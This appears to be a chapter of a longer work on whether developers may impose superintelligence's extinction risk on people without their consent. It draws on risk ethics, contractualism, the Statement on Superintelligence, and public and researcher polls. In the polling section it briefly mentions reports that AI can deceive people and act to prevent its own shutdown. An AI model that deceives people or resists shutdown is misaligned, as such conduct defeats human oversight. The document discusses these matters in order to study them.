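Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out the patient's right to refuse. However good the odds are, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who says no. A company that launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people, including those who would have said no. Philosophers call this risk imposition, exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone could accept every calculation that favours a launch and still deny that the company had the right to go ahead.

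### The taxi driver who asks

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Häggström admits that an AI model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but far more people could die, and nobody can say how likely that is. The driver also asked his passengers first, whereas Altman had asked hardly anyone.

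GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to take the risk. A driver who takes a dangerous risk without asking his passengers has gambled with their lives even if no one is hurt. Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". The first test had already taken place in July 1945, and the public had no say because the project was secret.

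Häggström does not demand zero risk. He would ignore a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, since crossing a street is more likely to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He finds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction harder to dismiss because it means 8,000 deaths on average, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk that someone would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Aaronson can accept 2% for himself, but that doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on a person who would accept only 0.01%.

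In medicine, informed consent means that the doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström concedes that this is a poor fit for technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project, and much of the progress that made people richer would never have happened. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that "informed consent" is the wrong name for what people give if they cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

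A worldwide vote would give democratic approval more than consent. If 70% of people agreed, 2.4 billion would not have. Majority approval still matters somewhat, since democracies sometimes expose dissenters to a risk of death, as when a parliament votes for war. In practice, no institution could hold the vote. An American election would consult about 4% of humanity, and billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out.

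### Everyone as an experimental subject

In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) compares AGI research with medical and psychological experiments that the law restricts because they could harm their subjects. Everyone on Earth would be a subject of AGI research. He proposes review boards like those in medicine, on which AI experts would decide whether a project might lead to AGI. If so, the project would lose its funding or be partially or completely banned, unless it was work on safety. He adds that an AGI might be conscious and able to suffer, so the research could also wrong the machine.

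Yampolskiy's comparison with medical review boards supports stronger protections than he asks for. A medical board checks that an experiment's risks are reasonable, but each subject can still refuse to take part. Yampolskiy's boards would check the risks without giving people the right to refuse them. His experts might also want the research to go ahead because it is in their own field. In the United States, medical boards must include at least one member who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution.

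### Would the same principle forbid driving?

Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger one another all the time. A driver may run somebody over, and anyone who stops to talk to a friend may give him the flu. Decker concludes that imposing a risk of death on others does not by itself make an action wrong, and that anyone who says otherwise about AI is probably being hypocritical.

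He is right that a rule against imposing any risk on people without their consent would forbid almost everything. Philosophers who write about risk accept this and have looked for a principle that allows careful driving but forbids playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This works well for a dented car, but less well for harms that people would live in dread of even if they knew they would be compensated, and it fails completely if the victim dies. Nozick thinks a society may forbid some risky actions for such reasons. After human extinction, no victims or heirs would be left to receive compensation, and nobody would be left to pay it.

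A developer could try paying people for the risk in advance. Suppose the launch has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the developer values each life at $1 million, a tenth of the US government's figure. It would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, about as much as the world produced in 2017. If the risk were one in a million, it would owe each person $1, or $8 billion in total, which a large company could raise. Requiring advance payment would therefore prevent dangerous launches but still allow some safer ones. But people who are paid have not necessarily agreed to the risk, and some would refuse the money.

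Hansson thinks people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this test because drivers endanger each other but all use the roads, even someone who never drives may one day need an ambulance, and voters can change the speed limit.

Superintelligence would have trouble passing the same test. Its developers would die too if it went wrong, but a farmer in Peru imposes no comparable risk on them and has no say in their safety rules. The launch might still benefit him if the risk were low and he received a real share of the gains. Hansson's principle therefore does not forbid superintelligence, but it requires much more than a developer's sincere belief that the gamble is good for humanity.

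### Before the launch or after it?

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a rule, contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternative. They don't add complaints together, so a million mild headaches cannot outweigh one death.

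When an action is risky, it is unclear whether people's complaints should depend on their prospects beforehand or on what happens to them. Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a damaged leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Before anyone knows who will die, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick would allow it. But about 1,000 children would then die, which is a far greater loss for each of them than a damaged leg.

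James Lenman also favours judging by people's prospects beforehand. He argues, roughly, that a careful driver can justify herself even to the person she hits, because that person had good reason to accept the rules of the road before the accident. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by contrast, Scanlon did not think a small probability made a victim's complaint weaker, though it could reduce how much care others had to take. He later moved towards judging by prospects.

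These views lead to very different conclusions about superintelligence. Hugo is 82 and has 8 years left, while Tessa is 17 and has 70. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to each of their lives, and a failed one would kill them both immediately. If p is the risk, launching raises the life expectancy of someone with n years left when

(1 − p) × (n + 20) > n, or p < 20 / (n + 20).

Hugo gains at any risk up to 71%, and Tessa at any risk up to 22%.

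If launching carries a 20% risk of extinction, it still raises Hugo's life expectancy from 8 years to 22.4 and Tessa's from 70 to 72. If only their prospects matter, neither has a complaint about the risk. If only the complaints of people actually harmed matter, Tessa's complaint about a failed launch is stronger than anyone's complaint about not launching, because she would lose 70 years and they would lose at most 20. Her complaint would be just as strong if the risk were one in a billion.

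The first conclusion seems too permissive, while the second would also forbid driving, unless taking enough care makes a risk acceptable. People know roughly what careful driving involves, such as staying sober, watching the road and maintaining the brakes, but nobody yet knows what would count as enough care in launching a superintelligence.

Extinction also differs from the vaccine case because the deaths would all happen together. The second vaccine will almost certainly kill some children, so someone will have a complaint, but a launch with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of harming nobody in this example. The taxi driver's passengers could fairly object that he had no right to risk their lives, even if he cleared the gap and got them home early. If only actual victims could complain, neither he nor a developer whose launch succeeded would have wronged anyone, which is hard to believe.

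Judging only by prospects has the opposite problem, because it treats a 20% chance that everyone dies like a lottery that kills 20% of people. Frick thinks contractualism covers only part of morality, and in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) he argues that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake. So he could agree that Hugo and Tessa have no personal complaint at 20% and still think the launch is wrong.

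### What if Hugo and Tessa disagree?

At a risk of 40%, a launch would raise Hugo's life expectancy from 8 years to 16.8 and lower Tessa's from 70 to 54. They agree about how dangerous the machine is and what it could do, but what is good for Hugo is bad for Tessa. In a town with 60 people like Hugo and 40 like Tessa, the decision depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
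| Simple majority | Launch | 60 in favour, 40 against |
| Two-thirds majority | Don't launch | 60% is too few |
| Veto for everyone | Don't launch | Any Tessa can refuse |
| Greatest total life expectancy | Don't launch | The Hugos gain 528 years and the Tessas lose 640 |
| The same, with the Hugos' gains counted twice | Launch | 1,056 against 640 |

Majority rule ignores that each Tessa loses nearly twice as much as each Hugo gains. Adding up the years gained and lost accounts for this, but the answer changes if the Hugos' years get just 22% more weight, so whoever chose the weights would practically be making the decision. Someone who gives priority to people with little time left would add that weight, while someone who thinks the Hugos have already had their share would give their years less weight.

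A veto protects everyone from an unwanted launch, but it favours whatever would happen by default. If the superintelligence were going to start tomorrow unless everyone agreed to stop it, one person could force the launch by refusing to agree. People who want a veto therefore have to explain why not launching should be the default.

Bostrom notes that the world's median age is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73. A person of median age therefore has roughly 40 years left, and would gain from a launch at any risk up to 33%. If everyone voted only to maximise their own lifespan, a majority would probably accept a 30% risk and reject a 40% one. Leaving children out of the vote would make approval more likely, because they have the most years to lose.

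The conflict depends on the benefit being fairly small. If success meant living 1,400 years, Tessa would gain at any risk up to 95% and Hugo at any up to 99%, so on these grounds both would favour a launch at 40% risk. Tessa might still refuse because she wanted humanity to survive, or did not want to live under a power that nobody could check.

### Agreement that nobody gave

A developer who cannot ask everyone might argue that people would agree if they understood what was at stake. Doctors reason this way about an unconscious patient who needs an emergency operation, because he cannot answer. If he is awake, they must ask him, and they may not operate against his will on the grounds that a wiser version of him would have agreed. Like the patient who is awake, most of the people a launch would endanger can answer for themselves.

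Häggström considers a similar defence of Bostrom's calculations, which is that people who recoil from the gamble are confused and really want what would give them the longest and happiest lives. He calls this paternalism. He is not against all paternalism, but he objects to imposing a 95% chance of killing everyone in exchange for the prospect of very long lives.

Imagined agreement also does not remove real conflicts. At a 40% risk, Tessa might understand everything and still say no. One could instead ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they were a Hugo or a Tessa. In the town, each would have a 60% chance of being a Hugo, and a launch would shorten their life expectancy by 1.1 years, so they would refuse if they cared only about years. This is a good way to think about fairness, but it gives the same answer as adding up everyone's years, and none of these people has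 actually agreed to anything.

People may agree to a risk without saying so, but only if they know what they are agreeing to and could refuse without undue hardship. John Locke argued that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. Someone might similarly say that people who use chatbots, or vote for politicians who leave AI companies alone, have accepted the risk from superintelligence. David Hume objected to Locke's argument on the grounds that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Many people have never used a chatbot, and those who have could not escape the risk by stopping, because a boycott would not protect anyone from an AI that killed everybody.

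### Can people consent to something nobody understands?

Even a worldwide vote would not give informed consent if nobody could explain the danger. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy contrasts a program that books flights with an AI that could discover new physics. Testers can check the booking program for specific mistakes, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. They cannot list the mistakes to check for in the physics AI, because they don't know what it might invent. A developer asking for humanity's consent therefore could not list the main risks with any confidence.

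But people sometimes consent to things that nobody understands well. In 1982 Barney Clark, a retired dentist dying of heart failure, agreed to receive the first permanent artificial heart. His doctors could not tell him how long he would live or what his life would be like, and he survived for 112 days. His consent could still be informed, because he could know how little they knew. He was also already close to death, was risking only his own life, and had a key that could switch the machine off.

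Voters could make a similar choice if someone told them honestly how much was unknown. They might refuse because of the uncertainty, or accept the risk for the sake of the benefits. They would find it harder than Clark did to get honest information, because much of what they heard would come from companies that hoped to launch a superintelligence. Häggström thinks those companies should have to show convincingly that the risk is small. The companies can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, since Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10–25% in 2023. Once a superintelligence was running, voters might be unable to withdraw their consent.

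### Nobody agreed to wait, either

Supporters of an early launch can argue that if launching without Tessa's consent wrongs her, delaying without Hugo's consent may wrong him too. Hugo will probably be dead in 8 years if nobody builds the machine, and nobody has asked him whether he is willing to wait.

Many philosophers would answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Strangers who keep both their kidneys do not wrong a patient who needs one, even though he never agreed to their keeping them. Similarly, a company that decides not to build a superintelligence lets Hugo die of old age but does not kill him. If the company builds one and it kills Tessa, the company has caused her death.

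This answer works less well for a ban. A government that bans superintelligence prevents other people from trying to save Hugo, which is more like pulling a lifeguard back from the water than staying on the beach. But sometimes it is right to stop a rescuer. Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people and can reach them only by running over someone stuck on the road. The driver must not go on, even though five people will die instead of one, and a police officer who stopped him would not have murdered the five.

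Foot's driver is certain to kill someone, but a launch might kill nobody. We rightly let ambulances speed through traffic to save patients, even though this endangers everyone nearby, partly because the danger is small, drivers must follow rules, and any of us might need an ambulance one day. The people a superintelligence would endanger are also largely the people it might save. Hugo is both the man on the road and one of the five, so his own interests do not count against the launch. The distinction between doing and allowing matters most for Tessa when the risk is above 22%, and for anyone who would refuse at any risk.

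The best time to launch can depend on how much worse killing is than letting die. Suppose a launch now has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and another year of research would lower that to 4.5%. Waiting would prevent 40 million deaths from a failed launch on average. But about 62 million people would die of other causes during the year, and if a successful launch ended almost all such deaths at once, launching now would save nearly 60 million of them on average. Someone who counts all these deaths equally should therefore launch now, while someone who thinks killing is twice as bad as letting die should wait, because the 40 million deaths would count as 80 million.

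The people a ban protects may also owe Hugo something. Nozick thinks people may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, but they must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. If Tessa's generation forbids superintelligence for its own safety, it might similarly owe Hugo's generation a serious attempt to treat ageing by other means, which seems fair.

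### What would the people at risk get in return?

Bostrom and colleagues approach the problem through fairness instead of permission. They argue that a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else, so she should receive a fair share of the benefits if things go well. More generally, they propose that governments consider arranging compensation for people whom others expose to risk, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm. But they caution that if innovators had to pay for every risk they created and received nothing for the wider benefits, they might give up valuable projects.

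Sharing the wealth could be cheap if superintelligence made the world rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy became 50 to 75 times as large as it was in 2017. A very rich country could then transform poor people's lives by giving away as little as 0.1% of its income. They argue that making sure the rich gave something would matter much more than making them especially generous.

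They also think that selfish people have a reason to promise this now. While nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence, an agreement to share works like insurance, because anyone might lose. Most people would also rather be sure to control their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. This reason weakens as the likely winners become clearer. Yampolskiy said in September that only the United States and China were training the most powerful models. If he is right, people elsewhere already know that they probably won't build the first superintelligence, and the leaders need insurance less.

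A promise to share the benefits might win over some people who would otherwise refuse. At a 40% risk, Tessa would break even if success also made each year of her life about 30% better. If the Hugos could guarantee that, she might agree to the launch. But the guarantee would not help her after a failure, and she would need a way to enforce it after a success. Money and longer life also cannot compensate people who do not want them, such as someone who objects to the whole project on religious grounds.

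A fair share of the benefits does not replace permission either. A man who secretly bets his neighbour's savings and hands over half the winnings has behaved better than one who keeps everything, but he still should have asked. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that sharing the benefits replaces consent. The girl would bear the risk "whether or not" she consented, and their principle is about what she should then receive.

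### A ban with two conditions

The best-known proposal that requires public agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement, quoted in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute reported that some researchers at the leading AI companies also signed. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

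Supporters disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a clear call for a global ban and contrasted it with a 2023 appeal for a temporary pause. Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and only asked for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are reasonable, because development would have to stop but could resume once the conditions were met. How long that took would depend on how strictly people interpreted the conditions.

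The wording does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, how much public support is strong, or whether support in one country would be enough. "Buy-in" is also weaker than informed consent, since a company might win it through advertising. Requiring scientific agreement helps with this, because voters would at least have independent evidence that the machine was safe.

That requirement also means that consent alone would not lift the Statement's prohibition. If everyone on Earth understood that a launch had a 10% chance of killing them all and still wanted to go ahead, the prohibition would apply, because scientists could not agree that the launch would be safe. Someone who thinks people may risk their own lives would find this too strict, at least if they ignore future generations. Children born after a successful launch might be glad of the decision, but nobody could have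 asked them beforehand, and a failed launch would prevent them from ever being born.

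## What do people say they want?

The Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its ban, and polls can help show whether that support exists. The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the Statement. The consultancy that ran it surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national population (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The margin of error was about two percentage points.

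Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" works on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which makes it roughly AGI. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Respondents then said how, if at all, companies should develop each kind:

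| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, presumably because some people were unsure. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* says the public broadly agrees with the Statement. That is fair, since 64% wanted either no superhuman AI at all or none until it was safe. But nearly half of those who wanted a ban would keep it even if both of the Statement's conditions were met.

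Only 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because his 95% includes everyone who was unsure or ambiguous, as well as about 11% who were content for companies to develop it in the normal way. Still, these 11% and the 5% who wanted speed add up to 16%, which is very little support for carrying on as now.

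The institute campaigns for a ban, so the survey's wording should be checked for bias. Respondents read that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks", which is reasonably balanced. They also read that many AI researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or weeks. That may be true, but reading it probably made some people more cautious.

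### Benefits and dangers

The pollsters also asked whether various benefits were good reasons to develop superhuman AI, and whether various dangers were good reasons not to. Of the people polled, 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% said the same of creating abundance. The possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to, according to 66%. Since 67% and 66% add up to 133%, at least 33% must have accepted good reasons on both sides.

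*Beyond Killer Robots*, a 2026 study of nine countries, measures benefits and risks separately because someone may consider AI both highly beneficial and highly dangerous, or neither. A poll that makes people choose between "mostly good" and "mostly bad" hides this.

The cures Amodei promises were more popular than Bostrom's main benefit, centuries of life. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI according to 83% of people, and 8% disagreed. By contrast, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% thought it was a bad one. The questions concerned different kinds of AI, so the gap does not show exactly how people feel about living much longer.

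Americans are also pessimistic about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A later survey, reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found that 10% of the public and 33% of people who work with AI took a favourable view of its long-term impact. Both surveys asked about AI as a whole, so they don't measure opinion of a benevolent superintelligence that worked as promised.

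### Do the old and the poor want it sooner?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose if it fails. The American poll suggests that most older people, at least, do not want one. People aged 55 or over made up 45% of those who wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was safe. If people that age are about 40% of US adults, roughly 72% of them took that view, compared with 59% of younger adults. Those who wanted development to continue tended to be younger than other adults (39% were under 35), and 66% were men.

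Bryson Gillette's poll ranks the policies that each income group supported most. An immediate pause came second in households earning less than $50,000 a year, behind slow and heavily regulated development, but was not among the top three in richer households. So poorer people seem no more eager for development than anyone else, though a ranking cannot show how large the difference is. The poll does not break down its results by health.

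Bostrom was writing about people's interests, which he cautions can differ from the preferences they state, so these results do not refute him. By his formula, 80-year-old Ruth should want a launch within months. She might oppose one because she doubts the new medicine would work, cares more about her granddaughter Ella's safety, or thinks she has lived long enough. Only the first reason could be a mistake about her own prospects. Anyone who wants an early launch for Ruth's sake should at least admit that most people her age seem to want to wait.

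The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette scored respondents out of 16 on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Of those who scored 12 or more, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored 7 or less.

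But the design of the quiz partly explains this result. People earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown, so high scorers were more likely to have heard alarming news about AI. The pattern is different when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. They may support it because they understand the technology better than other people, or because they have more to gain from it.

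### What do AI researchers think?

Katja Grace, who doubts parts of the case for catastrophe, has led four AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts ran the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

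The survey asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Like the Nordic experts' answers, these can't be used directly in Anna's and Ben's calculations, because they also depend on whether anyone builds such an AI.

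Researchers also divided 100% probability among five possible long-term outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In the 2023 round, the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In the same round, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

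Researchers who see a serious danger do not necessarily want AI to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said a faster pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the present one. If 51% put the danger at 10% or more and only 34% preferred a slower pace, then at least a sixth of researchers see a danger that large and do not want AI to slow down. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk, and others may doubt that slowing down would make AI safer. Support for safety research was much broader, with 72% wanting more of it.

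Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. In 2023 it also looked separately at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result can't be due to committed campaigners.

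The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used. The answers date from long before the Hugging Face attack.

The Cybernews survey of October 2026 is newer but much smaller. Nearly 40% of the 103 researchers surveyed wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to Playtech. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

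### Why a letter is not a survey

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development, when it appeared in July 2026. Their opinion matters because they know the technology well and their jobs depend on it. But the number of signatures doesn't measure what proportion of AI employees agree with them.

If the companies employed 20,000 people in total, the signatories would be 5.5% of the staff. Some of the others might disagree with the letter, agree but fear for their careers, or never have seen it. A survey of 500 randomly chosen employees would reveal much more about the whole workforce, despite including fewer than half as many people.

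Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered nearly the same question about extinction as AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Slight changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that worried people are more likely to attend.

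Interviews can also be unrepresentative. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom think extinction is a real possibility. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the interviewees are not a representative sample. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and many worked on safety. Their reasons may still be good, and readers can judge them without knowing how many colleagues agree.

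### How the question changes the answer

Two YouGov polls of Americans from 2025 seem to contradict each other, because more people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity than were concerned about it. In March, 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, according to the Future of Life Institute. In October, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

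Opinion may have changed over those seven months, but the questions also differ. Someone might think AI will probably destroy humanity in a thousand years and not be concerned about it now. People may also mean different things by "somewhat likely". One person might use it for a 60% chance, and another for a 5% chance because that seems high for something so terrible. Neither poll can be turned into an estimate of p(doom).

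The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In one older American poll, 30% of people said the pace of AI development was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain, so just under half presumably thought it was too fast. In another, by the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred slowing AI down. Both results appear in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. A mildly uneasy person might call the present pace fine if offered that answer, but choose "slow down" when the choice is between that and "speed up". When the AI Policy Institute asked a more detailed version of its question, support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%, while support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

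Pollsters can also get high figures by combining answers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 83% of Americans want to regulate AI or slow it down, according to the AI Policy Institute. That figure could include both people who want companies to label fake videos and people who want to shut down every AI laboratory.

Researchers' answers also depend on wording. AI Impacts asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The two events seem almost the same, but the dates by which researchers gave them a 50% chance were 56 years apart. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with the median of 10%, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance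 if asked and still spend more time worrying about fake news. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The order of questions can also affect the answers. If the American pollsters asked their questions in the order the report presents them, people had just considered extinction and five other dangers when they said how companies should develop superhuman AI. They had also considered six benefits, but frightening possibilities may be easier to remember. Asking half the sample about policy first would show whether the order mattered.

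People are especially easy to influence on subjects they have hardly thought about, and many seem to have no settled view on superintelligence. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. At least 37% therefore supported both, although companies cannot do both at once. Among people with the lowest knowledge scores, an immediate pause was the second most popular policy, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Some of them probably agreed with whatever the pollsters suggested. So many polls find a general wish for caution that wording alone is unlikely to explain it, but polls are a poor guide to which policy people would choose.

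### Would people defer to a better judge?

Sparrow and Luck disagree about whether people should accept the power of a kind and far wiser machine. Polls can't settle that, but they offer some evidence about whether people would accept it. In a March poll of Americans, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI.

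That is probably part of the explanation, since people may not have believed the AI would be more accurate. But they might also have wanted someone who could explain the result, listen to an objection and take responsibility for a mistake. A republican would expect this, because a patient can challenge a doctor in ways that she cannot yet challenge a machine. The poll does not distinguish between these reasons, and its question was about involving a human, not about letting the human overrule the machine.

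The psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska tested whether people think of AI as they think of God. For *God-like robots* (2020), they asked people for their positive and negative attitudes to various beings and objects. The ratings of AI and robots resembled those of divine beings, while the ratings of humans were closer to those of natural objects. This suggests that Luck's comparison between a superintelligence and God comes naturally to many people, but it does not show that they would obey an AI.

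In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright report eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who were led to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, on matters ranging from food to investments and dental treatment. The researchers suggest this is because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes.

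Some well-known findings from experiments that remind people of religion did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments, so this one may not either. Considering a machine's advice about a mutual fund is also very different from living under its power, because the investor can ignore the advice or ask somebody else.

### Can a poll show consent?

A poll can show that people have not agreed to something. The 2025 poll would be strong evidence against a company's claim that Americans had accepted the risk of superintelligence. Even if the poll understated support by half, fewer than a third of adults would want companies to carry on as they are.

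Showing that people have agreed is much harder. Suppose scientists confirmed that a superintelligence was safe, and everyone except those who had answered "never" then supported building it. About 70% of Americans would be in favour, which might count as strong public buy-in. But the 30% who had said "never" represent about 80 million adults, and asking 600 people for their opinion does not get permission from everyone else, let alone from those who refuse.

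American polls also don't represent opinion worldwide. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A worldwide poll on superintelligence might therefore find more support than the American one did, though people who welcome AI in daily life could still refuse to risk extinction.

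The 2025 poll did not ask how much danger people would accept in return for the benefits, the question Jones and Bostrom try to answer. Two-thirds of Americans consider possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but that view could be held both by someone who would accept a 5% risk and by someone who would refuse a one-in-a-million risk.

Pollsters could learn more by offering different groups different gambles. One group might consider a 1% chance that everyone dies, in exchange for 20 more years of healthy life if they survive. Other groups might consider a 10% chance, or a longer life. Every group should also be able to choose to wait ten years for a safer launch, because people who reject a gamble today may only be rejecting the timing. Pollsters could then compare the answers of people like Hugo and Tessa to see whether older people do accept more risk when told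 what they might gain.

The results would still need careful interpretation, because survey respondents often answer in much the same way about a 1-in-1,000 chance of death as about a 1-in-10,000 chance. Someone who accepted a 1% risk of extinction might not have thought about how it differed from a 0.1% risk. For eight billion people, that difference is 72 million expected deaths.

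## Could the benefits be had without creating such an agent?

Most people in the 2025 American poll saw cures for disease as a good reason to develop AI, but few wanted companies to keep developing superhuman AI as they do now. Something less than a superintelligent agent could satisfy both wishes if it could find the cures. Researchers have proposed powerful tools that people control, an AI that explains the world without acting in it, and a guardian machine that delays superintelligence. All three are also ways of waiting, because they leave open the possibility of building a superintelligence later.

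### Tools that people control

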